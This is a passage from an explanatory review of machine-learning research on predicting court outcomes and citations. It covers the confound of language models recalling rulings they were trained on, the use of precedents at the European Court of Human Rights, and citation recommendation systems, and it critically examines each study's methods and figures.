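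Tippett and colleagues cite earlier work in which documents written by self-represented litigants were poor predictors of the outcome. Basic details unrelated to the merits of the complaint predicted it slightly better than the text did. Forecasts may therefore be least reliable for the people with the least access to legal advice.

### When a language model already knows the ruling

Large language models can read a whole brief and need no coded variables, but they are difficult to test on old cases because their training text may contain the Court's opinion, news reports and students' notes on the same case. A model given the facts of *Grutter* may answer correctly because it was trained on many texts that state those facts followed by the result.

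Removing the parties' names may not prevent a model from recalling a famous case, because the facts are often distinctive. Obscure rulings are written about less, so the score depends partly on how well known the test cases are. This kind of memory doesn't help predict the outcome of a pending case.

The best remedy is to test the model on cases decided after its training data ends and compare its accuracy on those with its accuracy on older cases. If accuracy drops sharply at the cut-off date, the model was probably recalling many of the older rulings. Both groups should come from the same court and contain similar disputes, and each needs its own baseline because the Court may reverse more often in some years than in others. The model must also not have web search. Neither Fernandes nor Raina and colleagues could rule out recall in their Strasbourg tests.

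*How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, October 2026) gives an idea of how large the effect can be. The study gave ten recent models the facts of 110 Supreme Court cases and a yes-or-no question about each. Without any information about the judge, the models matched the Court's answer 90.9 percent of the time, compared with 57.3 percent for always choosing the more common answer.

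Zheng and colleagues attribute this to recall, and they are very likely right. The best Supreme Court forecasts described above reach about 75 percent on a mix of easy and hard cases, and these 110 cases should be harder than average because all of them had a dissent. The latest case dates from June 2025, and the models were released in 2026. The facts and questions come from Oyez, a website whose case pages normally also give the Court's answer, so a model may have been trained on the exact questions together with their answers.

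### Predicting a justice from past opinions

The study mainly tested whether a model could predict how a particular justice would answer. Each test case has one majority opinion and one dissent, which give opposite answers to the question. A model whose input does not identify the justice must give the same answer for both, so its accuracy is always 50 percent.

Zheng and colleagues then gave the models a profile of the judge. A law professor helped write 14 questions about legal philosophy, such as whether a judge follows the text of a law or its purpose, and whether the meaning of the Constitution is fixed or changes. The language models answered these questions for each of the judge's earlier opinions, scoring one side as −1 and the other as +1. The researchers then averaged the scores. The input did not include the judge's name or say whether the judge had been in the majority.

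| Model | Gave the Court's answer without a profile | Right with a profile: majority authors | Right with a profile: dissenters | Right with a profile: overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 95% | 89% | 53% | 71% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 93% | 80% | 57% | 68% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 82% | 49% | 65% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95% | 88% | 36% | 62% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 92% | 83% | 20% | 52% |
| Average of all ten | 91% | 83% | 41% | 62% |

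The profile raised average accuracy from 50 to 61.7 percent. The models must have used some information in it, because a meaningless profile would have changed their answers equally often for majority authors and dissenters, leaving overall accuracy at 50 percent. Still, they were right about dissenters less than half the time, which suggests that they often relied more on the remembered ruling than on the profile.

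The models could have done this without much legal reasoning. A model that has memorized that the Court's conservative majority ruled for a business can predict that a judge whose profile looks liberal dissented. In one version of the test, leaving out the question closest to political ideology reduced the gain only from 11.9 to 10.1 points, but other answers, such as a preference for a fixed Constitution, also tend to separate conservative from liberal justices. Thirteen of the 14 questions improved accuracy when used alone, which could mean that many of them measure the same division.

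The profile might also reveal the justice's identity. There were only 11 target justices, and a model could recognise one from an unusual combination of views and then recall how that justice voted. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and suggest tests with unfamiliar cases and altered profiles. Another useful test would replace the profile with the party of the president who appointed the justice. If the models predicted votes as well from the party alone, there would be little reason to think they were applying legal philosophy.

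The equal numbers of majority opinions and dissents also make the profile look more useful than it would be in practice. It cost the models 7.9 points on majority authors and gained them 31.4 points on dissenters. If a share d of a justice's votes are dissents, the profile helps only when

31.4 × d > 7.9 × (1 − d)

that is, when the justice dissents in more than about 20 percent of cases. Many justices may not, since the Court is often unanimous or nearly so, as *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) notes. This calculation applies to rulings the models remember. For a new case they would have no ruling to fall back on, and the profile could be worth more or less.

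If the result holds up on new cases, it would show that judges' general views help to predict their votes when the Court is divided. Those views may be about law as well as politics. Whether to follow a statute's text or its purpose is a legal question, and a judge may answer it consistently even when the result is politically unwelcome. We therefore cannot tell from a profile that predicts votes whether a judge is following a legal theory or a political preference. Lawyers have long read judges' past opinions to predict how they will rule, though France has restricted the use of judges' identities for prediction.

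### Which disputes reach a ruling

The Supreme Court receives thousands of petitions a year and chooses which to hear. Its reversal rate of 63 percent therefore describes only the cases it accepted, and does not mean that lower courts are usually wrong. The models above do not predict whether the Court will take a case, which is the first thing a losing party who has just filed a petition needs to know. Selection may also explain some of the patterns the models use. Martin and colleagues suggest that O'Connor's tendency to affirm conservative rulings from one circuit probably came from the way cases reached the Court, not from the circuit itself.

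In the lower courts, the parties do much to determine which cases reach a decision. Lera, Firouzi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Predicting civil litigation outcomes and the evolution of case complexity* that the parties may settle at any stage, while most prediction studies look only at cases that a court decided. If employers settle the claims they expect to lose, the remaining cases will make employees' claims look weaker than they are. A worker who relied on a forecast based on those cases might accept too small a settlement.

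Researchers can add to the problem by simplifying the outcomes. Tippett and colleagues had both sides' opening briefs for 604 cases but used only the 444 in which the court granted or denied the motion in full. They left out partial rulings, which usually let an employee take at least one claim to trial, and they acknowledge that this understates how well employees do. An employee with three claims may care most about having one survive the motion, because the prospect of a trial can persuade the employer to settle.

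## Whether precedents help predict outcomes

Most of the programs described so far predict the outcome of a case from its text alone. A lawyer would also look up how the court decided similar cases. Researchers have added precedents either by giving a program the cases that the judges cited or by having it search for similar ones. Scores usually rise, but it is harder to show that this is because the program follows precedent.

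### Halsbury and Goodhart

Lawyers call the part of a judgment that binds later courts its *ratio decidendi*, the reason for deciding. Passing remarks, or *obiter dicta*, are not binding. Valvoda, Pimentel and colleagues (2021), in *What About the Precedent*, compared two views of where to find the ratio. In 1907 Lord Halsbury located it in the judge's reasoning, while in 1930 Arthur Goodhart argued that it consists of the earlier case's facts and outcome. Goodhart noted that many judgments contain little or no reasoning, and that if the facts did not bind, a new case with identical facts could end differently.

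The argument over *Copland* in Bărbulescu's case illustrates the difference. On Halsbury's view, the reasoning that brought e-mails from work under Article 8 is what counts, and it might also cover an employer who had banned personal use. On Goodhart's view, the ban makes the facts different, and the court has to decide how much that matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* lists the question of when two cases count as the same among the main philosophical problems of precedent.

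Halsbury's view is still the conventional one, according to Valvoda and colleagues, but judges who disagree with a precedent discuss its facts more than his view would suggest. One likely reason is that pointing to a factual difference is easier than overruling the earlier case. *Mining Legal Arguments in Court Decisions* (2022) explains that the Strasbourg court can overrule an earlier decision only if it was fundamentally flawed.

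### Measuring what a precedent adds

Valvoda and colleagues turned this disagreement into a prediction problem. They trained one program on the facts of each new Strasbourg case alone. A second also received the facts and outcomes of the precedents the judges had cited, and a third received the reasoning and outcomes of those precedents. If the precedents' reasoning improved predictions more than their facts did, the researchers would count that as evidence for Halsbury's view.

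They measured the help as mutual information, which is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Write O for the outcome, F for the facts of the new case and P for the material from the precedents. Then

mutual information = H(O | F) − H(O | P, F)

where H(O | F) is the uncertainty that remains about the outcome once one knows the facts. Nobody can calculate these uncertainties exactly, because that would take the true probability of every outcome given every possible text. Valvoda and colleagues therefore estimated each one from the average loss of a trained program on test cases. The loss on a case is −ln p, where p is the probability that the program gave to the outcome that actually occurred. The unit is the nat, and a coin toss has 0.69 nats of uncertainty.

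Here is an invented example with three cases:

| Case | Actual outcome | Probability given to it from the facts alone | Probability given to it with precedents |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Violation | 0.6 (loss 0.51) | 0.9 (loss 0.11) |
| B | No violation | 0.5 (loss 0.69) | 0.8 (loss 0.22) |
| C | Violation | 0.7 (loss 0.36) | 0.6 (loss 0.51) |
| Average loss | | 0.52 | 0.28 |

The estimate is 0.52 − 0.28 = 0.24 nats. The precedents made the prediction for case C worse, but they helped on average.

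The real experiment used 9,585 judgments that cited at least one other case in the collection, and set aside 982 of them as the test set. The programs had to predict violations of 30 articles of the Convention and its protocols at once. The last column shows each loss converted back into the typical probability a program gave to the complete correct answer.

| Input | Average loss | Mutual information | Typical probability of the correct answer |
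|---|---|---|---|
| Facts of the new case | 2.99 | – | 5.0% |
| With the precedents' facts | 2.81 | 0.18 | 6.0% |
| With the precedents' reasoning | 2.68 | 0.31 | 6.9% |

The abstract gives 0.38 nats for the reasoning, but the results section gives 0.31, which is the correct result of 2.99 − 2.68. The abstract also states that the facts share 58 percent less information than the reasoning. That figure probably comes from dividing 0.18 by 0.31, but the result means that the facts share 58 percent as much information as the reasoning, or 42 percent less.

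### Whether the result favours Halsbury

Valvoda and colleagues conclude that Halsbury's view is the more widely used at Strasbourg, but their programs read very little of each precedent. The programs used Longformer, a language model that can accept 4,096 tokens, but the researchers had only enough memory for 1,024. Half of those went to the new case. The other 512 had to hold the outcomes and text of the precedents, and an average judgment cited about ten precedents in the collection. The programs can therefore often have read little beyond the opening of one precedent.

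That matters because the reasoning section of a Strasbourg judgment usually opens by naming the article the applicant invoked, while the facts section does not mention the Convention's articles. A program could use that opening to work out what the new case was about without learning any legal test. The reasoning also repeats the most important facts. Santosh, Haddad and Grabmair (2024), in *ECtHR-PCR*, tested programs that search for the cases a judgment would cite. They suggest this repetition is one reason that searching only the reasoning sections of earlier judgments worked better than searching the facts and reasoning together. If they are right, better scores from the reasoning do not clearly show whether Halsbury or Goodhart is right.

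The results for single articles were mixed:

| Article | Nats from precedents' facts | Nats from precedents' reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 2, right to life | 0.014 | 0.010 |
| 4, slavery and forced labour | 0.020 | 0.011 |
| 9, thought and religion | 0.005 | −0.003 |
| 11, assembly | 0.018 | −0.004 |
| 3, torture | 0.028 | 0.047 |
| 6, fair trial | 0.042 | 0.089 |
| 8, private and family life | 0.063 | 0.084 |
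| 10, expression | 0.003 | 0.034 |

For the first four articles, the facts helped more. Valvoda and colleagues suggest that these articles deal with concepts that are hard to define. Article 2, for instance, raises questions about abortion and euthanasia, so judges may lack a settled test and rely instead on cases with similar facts. Article 3 has no exceptions, which should make a test easier to develop.

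This is plausible, but the differences are too small to support it. True mutual information cannot be negative, so the negative estimates roughly indicate the method's error. They go down to −0.007 for Article 18, while the estimates for the facts exceed those for the reasoning by only 0.004 to 0.009 nats for Articles 2, 4 and 9. The gap is wider for Article 11, but Valvoda and colleagues warn that there are too few cases per article for conclusive tests. The overall result is also uneven across articles, with Article 6 alone accounting for 0.047 of the 0.13 nats by which the estimate for the reasoning is higher.

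### Rejected claims and claims that nobody made

The usual Strasbourg data list the articles that the Court found violated and put a zero beside every other article. After the 2016 Chamber judgment, Bărbulescu's case would have had a zero both for Article 8, which he had invoked and lost on, and for the prohibition of slavery, which had nothing to do with the case. A program can predict the zero for slavery just by recognising that the dispute is about e-mails, without learning what the Court treats as a violation of privacy at work.

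Both successful and rejected claims move that line. The Court extends an article to new facts when it finds a violation, and identifies facts that the article does not cover when it rejects a claim. If the Chamber's judgment had stood, governments could have cited it against other employees whose employers had banned personal use of computers. A dataset that records this rejection in the same way as an article nobody mentioned loses that information about the article's limits.

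In *On the Role of Negative Precedent in Legal Outcome Prediction*, Josef Valvoda, Ryan Cotterell and Simone Teufel extracted the applicants' claims from the judgments and labelled each article as violated, claimed but rejected, or not claimed. The last two are both coded as zero when articles are marked only as violated or not. They tested whether programs could identify the rejected claims (the negative outcomes) from the facts section.

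Their **joint model** chooses among the three labels for each article, so it learns from violations and rejections together and cannot give an article both labels. Their **claim-outcome model** splits the problem in two. One part estimates the probability c that the applicant claimed a breach of the article, and the other estimates the probability v that the Court found a violation if so. The program combines them:

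- violated: c × v
- rejected: c × (1 − v)
- not claimed: 1 − c

For example, if c is 0.9 and v is 0.4, the three probabilities are 0.36, 0.54 and 0.10, and the program predicts a rejected claim.

The table gives F1 scores pooled over all articles, so common articles count for more.

| Program | Language model | Violations | Rejected claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels | – | – | 11.12 |
| Separate classifiers | BERT | 75.06 | 6.62 |
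| Separate classifiers | LEGAL-BERT | 74.85 | 10.09 |
| Classifiers with a shared language model | LEGAL-BERT | 76.73 | 9.44 |
| Joint model | Longformer | 77.15 | 16.24 |
| Joint model | LEGAL-BERT | 76.96 | 21.93 |
| Claim-outcome model | BERT | 74.80 | 24.01 |

The researchers contrast a score of 75.06 for violations with one of 10.09 for rejected claims, which is worse than random labelling. They attribute both scores to the same model, but the first comes from BERT and the second from LEGAL-BERT. The gap is even wider when BERT is used for both. The new models' best scores, 77.15 and 24.01, also come from two different designs.

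The joint model's gain on violations is modest. Classifiers that simply shared one language model had reached 76.73, so most of the improvement seems to come from training on both kinds of outcome. The gain on rejected claims is much larger, but the researchers do not attribute it to better legal understanding. Claims are fairly easy to predict from the facts, and the claim-outcome model labels a claim as rejected when a claim seems likely and a violation does not.

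### Why rejections are hard to predict

A shortage of examples does not explain the low scores. The training data for Article 13, on the right to an effective remedy, contained 1,197 rejected claims and 1,031 violations, yet neither the separate classifiers nor those with a shared language model correctly identified any rejected claims under that article.

Valvoda, Cotterell and Teufel suspect that distinguishing causes the difficulty. They argue that a court usually finds a violation because the new case resembles an earlier violation, but usually rejects a claim because the case differs from the precedent in some way. If so, a classifier that looks for similarities would do well on violations, which would look alike, and badly on rejections, which would each have their own reason.

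*Wetjen and Others v. Germany* is their example. The German authorities had taken children into care because their religious parents caned them, and the parents complained under Article 8. The training data contained two related cases. In one, the Court had found a violation in a dispute over returning a child to a father who had joined an ultra-orthodox Jewish movement. In the other, it had accepted Germany's refusal to let a divorced father see his daughter because the parents quarrelled during visits. The first case shares religion and alleged violence with *Wetjen*, but the second is closer in law because the state had intervened to protect a child. The claim-outcome model correctly predicted that the parents would lose, while the best separate classifiers predicted wrongly. This case is only an illustration, since a model that predicts more rejections will get some of them right for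 poor reasons.

The labels may be part of the problem too. The researchers counted every claim on which the Court did not find a violation as a rejection. That would include complaints the Court did not examine, such as many under Article 3 in cases about killings. No program could use the facts to learn a legal reason for labeling those complaints as rejected.

The researchers did not give their programs the claims, because claims do not exist until a lawyer has dealt with the case. But a lawyer who wants a forecast has usually chosen the claims already, so the useful score for that lawyer is how well a program separates successful from unsuccessful claims when it is given them.

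### Which earlier cases a classifier relies on

A classifier's training cases shape its predictions, although it does not cite them. In *Towards Explainability in Legal Outcome Prediction Models*, Valvoda and Cotterell (2024) estimated how much the loss on a test case would change if one training case were given slightly more weight in training. They then checked whether the most influential training cases were also precedents for the test case.

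The highest correlation was 0.18, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match. Valvoda and Cotterell conclude that the programs use precedent differently from human judges. However, the 0.18 is for all earlier cases that involved the same claims and ended in the same violations, rather than for cases that judges cited. A classifier learns to recognize a violation from examples of it, so some correlation would appear even if the classifier did not treat any case as precedent.

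For cases that the judges did cite, the correlation was at most 0.013. It could not have been high, because cited cases made up well under 1 percent of the possible pairs. Even a program that ranked every cited case first would have a correlation below about 0.1. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how the programs differ than of whether they failed. The most accurate program, with an F1 of 0.68, matched precedent less closely overall than the least accurate, with an F1 of 0.64.

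### Citations that judges choose while writing

A forecast cannot use the citations in the judgment, because the judges choose them while writing it. A court that has decided to reject a claim has reason to cite earlier rejections. The 2021 experiment gave its programs both the cited cases and their outcomes, so some of the 0.31 nats may come from citations that reveal the court's decision. Raina and colleagues' test of GPT-5.4 has the same weakness, because it gave the model the precedents that the Court later cited.

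Valvoda and Cotterell's counts allow a rough check of whether the judges' selection of precedents reveals the outcome. Among the cited cases that they could classify, about 92 percent of the matches were with the same outcome as the new case, compared with 90 percent among all earlier cases that involved the same claims. On this measure, the selection reveals little about who won beyond showing which articles were at issue. The measure is crude, because many citations fit none of the categories and the text of a cited judgment may reveal more than its outcome.

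Telling a program which articles are at issue is not leakage, since applicants know which ones they invoked. But a program could get that information from the application form without reading any precedents. A fairer version of the 2021 experiment would give every program the claims, then add the precedents the parties cited in their submissions. The American briefs studied by Tippett and colleagues come closer to this design, because lawyers chose the citations before the ruling.

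### Programs that find precedents themselves

A program that searches for earlier cases does not need the judges' citations. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Precedent-Enhanced Legal Judgment Prediction with LLM and Domain-Model Collaboration*, built such a system for Chinese criminal cases. It works in four steps:

1. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 summarises the facts under three headings: the defendant's intent, the conduct, and later circumstances such as surrender to the police.
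2. BERT, fine-tuned on judgments, proposes the three likeliest answers, such as three charges.
3. For each answer, a search program finds the most similar of 4,000 stored cases in which the court gave that answer.
4. The OpenAI model compares the new case with these three cases and chooses an answer.

In one case, the defendant had rented cars and sold them. BERT alone predicted "contract fraud", apparently because the facts mentioned a contract. After comparing the precedents, the full system correctly predicted plain fraud, since the contract had only been a means of getting the cars.

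Wu and colleagues tested the system on cases from the CAIL2018 benchmark and on newer ones. The OpenAI model could not have memorised the newer judgments, because its training text ended in September 2021. On the newer cases, precedents raised the accuracy for charges from 83.5 to 94.2 percent, while BERT alone scored 80.5 percent. The newer test set contains 1,698 cases, but nearly all of the system's percentages correspond to whole numbers out of 430, so Wu and colleagues probably ran the language model on a sample. Even in a sample of that size, a gain of almost 11 points would be far too large to be due to chance.

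The precedents may have helped mainly by explaining the labels. Adding them raised the share of newer cases in which the system chose the right article of the criminal law from 55 to 94 percent. An article number by itself gives a language model little information, and Wu and colleagues describe each precedent as a "supplementary explanation of the label". Quoting the text of the article might have worked as well, but they did not test this. The system then used the predicted article as a hint for predicting the charge. When they removed the hint and kept the precedents, accuracy for charges fell to 85.6 percent.

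### Smaller gains at Strasbourg

*PILOT* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) applied a similar idea to the European Court of Human Rights. The program finds the five most similar earlier cases and adds a weighted average of their outcomes to its analysis of the new case. It favours recent cases. At the best setting, a precedent about 6,000 judgments older than another, equally similar one counts half as much.

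PILOT's F1 was 0.715, compared with 0.694 for the best rival and 0.675 for BERT. Removing the search for precedents lowered PILOT's score by only 0.011. Much of its lead came from the parts of the program that adjust its predictions for changes over time. Those changes made a much larger difference, lowering BERT's score from 0.796 when Cao and colleagues split the cases at random to 0.677 when they tested it on later cases.

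Santosh, Elganayni and colleagues (2024), in *Incorporating Precedents for Legal Judgement Prediction on European Court of Human Rights*, trained their search program to look for cases with similar claims. They measured the similarity of two cases by dividing the number of articles that both applicants had invoked by the number that either had invoked. A case under Articles 3, 8 and 13 and another under Articles 3 and 13 would have a similarity of 2/3. The main program learned during training how much weight to give each retrieved case.

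The table compares the three systems with and without precedents. The "claimed articles only" score leaves out articles that nobody invoked, so it comes closest to what a lawyer with a list of claims would want to know.

| System | Score | Without precedents | With precedents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, newer cases | Charge, accuracy | 83.5 | 94.2 |
| Wu and colleagues, CAIL2018 | Charge, accuracy | 85.0 | 95.0 |
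| Wu and colleagues, newer cases | Prison term, accuracy | 35.8 | 43.5 |
| Cao and colleagues | Violations, pooled F1 | 70.1 | 71.2 |
| Santosh and colleagues | Violations, pooled F1 | 70.4 | 71.7 |
| Santosh and colleagues | Violations, macro-F1 | 64.2 | 69.1 |
| Santosh and colleagues | Claimed articles only, macro-F1 | 62.0 | 67.8 |

The Chinese gains look smaller when compared with other programs' results. On CAIL2018, BERT, one of the system's components, scored 89.1 percent for charges on its own, which was higher than the whole system scored without precedents. The best rival scored 91.5 percent. Wu and colleagues also divided the cases in that test at random, so some of the "precedents" may have been decided after the case being predicted.

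Both Strasbourg systems gained only about one point on the pooled score. Santosh and colleagues' system gained five points on macro-F1, which counts every article equally, because precedents helped most with articles that had few training examples. A classifier trained on only a handful of cases under an article may not learn a reliable pattern, but it can still use the outcome of a very similar precedent.

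The gain of almost 6 points on claimed articles is the most encouraging of the Strasbourg results, since it cannot come from recognising that an article is irrelevant. Some of the gain probably comes from the claims, however. In a simpler version, the researchers averaged the outcomes of retrieved cases with the program's own prediction. This raised the score by 0.8 points when the search relied only on what the program had learned from violations, and by 3.1 points when they trained the search on claims. The program without precedents never received the claims, so a fairer comparison would train it to predict them too.

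More recent systems, such as *NyayaRAG* and Chen and colleagues' sentencing model, combine precedents with statutes and other sources. Researchers can measure how much the precedents help only by removing them and keeping everything else the same.

Searching for precedents avoids leakage through the judges' citations, but all three systems in the table still start from facts that a court wrote for its judgment. In their earlier study of distracting features, Santosh and colleagues note that the Strasbourg court may highlight certain facts to show that a case resembles a precedent or differs from one. A search based on those facts could find the right precedent partly because the judges had already chosen it. Searching from communicated cases instead would reduce this problem, and the Court has published enough of them for a test.

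## Predicting which earlier cases a court will cite

Some researchers predict citations instead of using them to predict who wins. A program can forecast whether later judgments will cite a new judgment, which would help a court or publisher decide which judgments to make easy to find. It can also predict which case a judge or lawyer will cite next while drafting. The hardest task is to find the relevant earlier cases from the facts of a new dispute, before anyone has written the legal argument.

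### Whether anyone will cite a Dutch judgment

Dutch courts published 7.8 percent of their decisions online in 2021, and the council for the judiciary wants to reach 75 percent. In *Predicting citations in Dutch case law with natural language processing*, Schepers, Medvedeva and colleagues (2023) tried to filter out decisions that few people would need by predicting whether other decisions would cite a given decision within five years. This is forecasting in the strict sense, because the text exists before anyone can cite it.

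The researchers used about 242,000 decisions from the Supreme Court, the Council of State (the highest court for administrative law) and the district courts. They trained a linear support vector machine on the older decisions and tested it on the newest fifth. Its input was the text of each decision and its summary, plus details such as length, area of law, type of procedure and the number of citations to other courts. They ignored citations between rulings in the same dispute, since these don't show a decision's wider value.

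| Court | Share of test decisions later cited | Accuracy | Accuracy of always answering "uncited" | Matthews coefficient | Matthews coefficient without the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supreme Court | 43% | 80% | 57% | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Council of State | 38% | 55% | 62% | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| District courts | 10% | 57% | 90% | 0.17 | 0.13 |

Only the Supreme Court model was right more often than the trivial rule. Schepers and colleagues still recommend all three models as a first filter, because their "uncited" predictions are fairly reliable. For the district courts, 95 percent of those predictions were correct. But 90 percent of district court decisions go uncited, so a filter that hid decisions at random would be right about 90 percent of the time. The model's filter would hide about half of the test decisions, including 840 of the 3,079 that later decisions did cite.

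Apart from wording, the length of a judgment was the most useful feature for predicting whether a Supreme Court judgment would be cited. Two procedural articles let that court dismiss an appeal with little or no reasoning, and the article numbers were among the phrases associated with "uncited". Much of the model's success probably comes from separating these standard dismissals from reasoned judgments. A rule based only on whether a judgment mentions the two articles would have been a useful baseline.

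The model's errors show that citation counts can overstate a decision's importance. The researchers read 43 of the 433 Supreme Court decisions that the model had wrongly labelled "uncited". In 35 of them the court had given no substantive reasons. Later courts seem to have cited such decisions to justify leaving out their own reasons, and legal scholars did not consider the decisions authoritative, so the "uncited" label arguably reflected their importance better than the citations did.

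The counts also include citations from outside the courts. About 38 percent of the citations to the Supreme Court came from the Procurator General's Office, which advises it. The researchers had no access to citations in unpublished decisions, so "uncited" means uncited in the small share of decisions that is online.

### Asking experts which judgments matter

Lawyers can also label importance directly. In *Recognising Legal Characteristics of the Judgments of the European Court of Justice* (Contini, Piccolo and colleagues, 2022), legal experts labelled 1,704 judgments of the EU's highest court on the free movement of goods and people. They marked whether each judgment made a strong contribution to legal doctrine, for instance by creating a new principle, or only applied settled law, and whether the Court had left the final decision to a national court or legislator.

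The best neural network had an F1 of 0.376 for doctrinal importance and 0.463 for leaving the decision to others. The low score for importance is understandable, because whether a judgment extends a doctrine depends on what the law was before, which the text may not explain, and there were only about 250 test judgments. The low score for leaving the decision to others is more surprising, because the Court often does so in stock phrases such as "it is for the referring court to decide". A keyword search would have been a natural comparison.

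Contini and colleagues got higher scores, 0.569 and 0.605, when they classified single paragraphs. However, they gave each paragraph the label of its judgment and split the data at random. If paragraphs from one judgment were in both the training and test sets, the network could have recognised the judgment. When the researchers combined the paragraph predictions to make one for the whole judgment, the result was about 25 percent worse than classifying the full text.

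### Hubs and authorities in a citation network

A plain count treats every citation alike, while network methods give more weight to citations from cases that cite important precedents. Each case gets an authority score, which is the sum of the hub scores of the cases that cite it, and a hub score, which is the sum of the authority scores of the cases it cites. Each score depends on the other, so a program starts by giving every case a hub score of 1 and then recalculates both scores repeatedly.

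An invented example has five cases, A to E, from oldest to newest. B and C each cite A. D cites A and B. E cites only C.

| Case | Times cited | Authority, round 1 | Authority, round 2 | Authority, round 3 | Hub score after round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 10 | 34 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 4 | 14 | 34 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 34 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 48 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In round 2, A gets the round 1 hub scores of B, C and D, which are 3, 3 and 4. Only the proportions between scores matter. B settles at about 41 percent of A's authority, while C falls towards zero, although each has one citation. B does better because D, the case that cites it, also cites the popular case A. C would score close to zero even if it were the leading case in a small field such as salvage at sea.

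James Fowler and colleagues applied network measures to US Supreme Court precedents in 2007. Schepers and colleagues describe a 2008 study by Fowler and Sangick Jeon in which authority scores identified the decisions that experts call landmarks and gave signs of which decisions might become important later. A fair test would compare such a forecast with one based on a simple citation count, because a case with many past citations tends to attract more anyway. According to Schepers and colleagues, a 2017 study of the EU court by Derlén and Lindholm found that network measures did not always match expert opinion.

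### The next citation in a veterans' appeal

The US Board of Veterans' Appeals decides more than 50,000 appeals a year about benefits for disabled veterans. *Context-Aware Legal Citation Recommendation using Deep Learning* (Huang, Low and colleagues, 2021) describes a tool built to suggest citations to the Board's staff as they draft. The study used 324,309 decisions and a list of 4,287 authorities, most of them statutes and regulations rather than cases. The main programs received 256 tokens of a decision and had to predict the first authority cited in the next 128.

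| Method | Right with first suggestion | Right answer in top 5 | Right answer in top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most-cited authorities overall | 1.7% | 7.4% | 26.4% |
| Authorities cited in similar decisions | 10.2% | 25.5% | 45.4% |
| Similar wording before earlier citations | 16.4% | 41.1% | 66.2% |
| RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT | 65.6% | 82.8% | 91.7% |

These are some of the highest scores in the field, but veterans' law is narrow and the Board reuses long passages of standard text that already contain citations. RoBERTa's first suggestion was correct at least once for about 1,200 of the 2,037 authorities that came up in one pass over the test data. Nearly all of the others had appeared rarely or never as targets in training. Among the authorities it predicted well, frequency made no clear difference.

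### Quotations in US federal courts

Mahari, Stammbach and colleagues (2023) set a harder task in *LePaRD*, predicting the exact sentence a judge will quote. They searched 1.7 million US federal opinions for quotations of more than five words and matched them to sentences in the cited opinions. They found 1.8 million sentences that judges had quoted, about 4.3 million times in total. A program receives up to 300 words of the text before a quotation and has to pick the sentence that was quoted.

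Judges quote some sentences far more often than others. The top 1 percent account for 18 percent of the citations, and 64 percent appear only once. Mahari and colleagues therefore tested their programs on the 10,000, 20,000 and 50,000 most-cited sentences. Their best program used DistilBERT, a small version of BERT, and treated each sentence as a separate label.

Two later systems use newer language models. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *GuRE*, trained a model to write the passage likely to come next, then used BM25, a standard word-matching method, to find the real sentence closest to it. Yan and Iyer (2026), in *When Machines Speak*, turned each passage into a code of four symbols and trained a small Llama model to produce the code of the quoted sentence. The table gives the share of quotations for which the right sentence ranked first or in the top ten.

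| System | 10,000 sentences: first | 10,000 sentences: top ten | 50,000 sentences: first | 50,000 sentences: top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahari and colleagues, BM25 | 5% | 20% | 3% | 14% |
| Mahari and colleagues, DistilBERT | 20% | 59% | 12% | 39% |
| Kim and colleagues, BM25 with the written passage | 35% | 62% | 19% | 39% |
| Yan and Iyer | 29% | 68% | 17% | 49% |

Yan and Iyer present their result as a large improvement on DistilBERT, but they took the DistilBERT scores from the original study. Mahari, Stammbach and colleagues (2024) updated the dataset after publishing it, and Yan and Iyer's validation set for 10,000 sentences is four times the size of the original. Their model probably had far more training examples as well, so some of the gain may come from the data. The model also received the name of the citing case. An opinion supplies almost seven quotations on average, and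 if some of these were in the training set, the model could have learned to associate the case name with the precedents that opinion quotes.

All the scores are for sentences that judges quote often. In the original data, the 50,000 most-cited sentences account for about 1.03 million of the 4.3 million quotations, or 24 percent. DistilBERT had the right sentence in its top ten for 39 percent of those. Across all the quotations it would therefore find

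0.24 × 0.39 ≈ 0.09

or about 9 percent, because the other sentences are not on its list.

Within the list, Kim and colleagues' system also did better the more often judges had quoted a sentence. A search model they trained directly on the same data did worse on the popular sentences. They attribute this to its training method, which treats all the other sentences in a batch of examples as wrong answers. A popular sentence can appear several times in one batch, so the method sometimes penalises the model for choosing correctly.

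Kim and colleagues conclude that their system suits real use better because lawyers repeatedly need the popular passages. It would get more searches right, but an experienced lawyer probably knows the standard quotations already and would gain more from help with the obscure ones. The system would be more useful to someone without that experience.

### From the facts to the relevant precedents

All these programs start from text that someone wrote while making a legal argument. *LeCoPCR* (Santosh, Olguín Nolasco and Grabmair, 2025) instead used the facts sections of Strasbourg judgments. For each of about 3,200 judgments from 2018 to 2022, a program had to search some 14,100 earlier cases for the ones the Court cited in its reasoning. The Court cited about 12 of them per judgment on average.

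One method predicts the legal concepts first. In a Moldovan case about detention, for example, a language model produced phrases such as "reasonable suspicion" and "speediness of review" from the facts. The search program then received these phrases along with the facts.

To train the language model, the researchers needed examples of good concepts, which they extracted from the reasoning sections of older judgments. They wanted phrases that were important but did not repeat one another. For two phrases with importance q₁ and q₂ and similarity s, their method makes the chance of choosing both proportional to

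q₁² × q₂² × (1 − s²)

If two equally important phrases have a similarity of 0.9, the last factor is 0.19. If their similarity is 0.2, the factor is 0.96, so the method gives much more weight to the less similar pair.

| Search method | Cited cases found in top 50 | In top 100 | In top 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 22% | 27% | 61% |
| Longformer | 24% | 34% | 76% |
| Longformer with predicted concepts | 26% | 39% | 79% |
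| Longformer with concepts from the actual reasoning | 33% | 44% | 83% |

With the predicted concepts, a lawyer would find about three of the 12 cited cases in the first 50 results and would have to read about 1,000 results to find four-fifths of them. Santosh and colleagues describe the program as a first step, after which another program would have to put the best candidates at the top.

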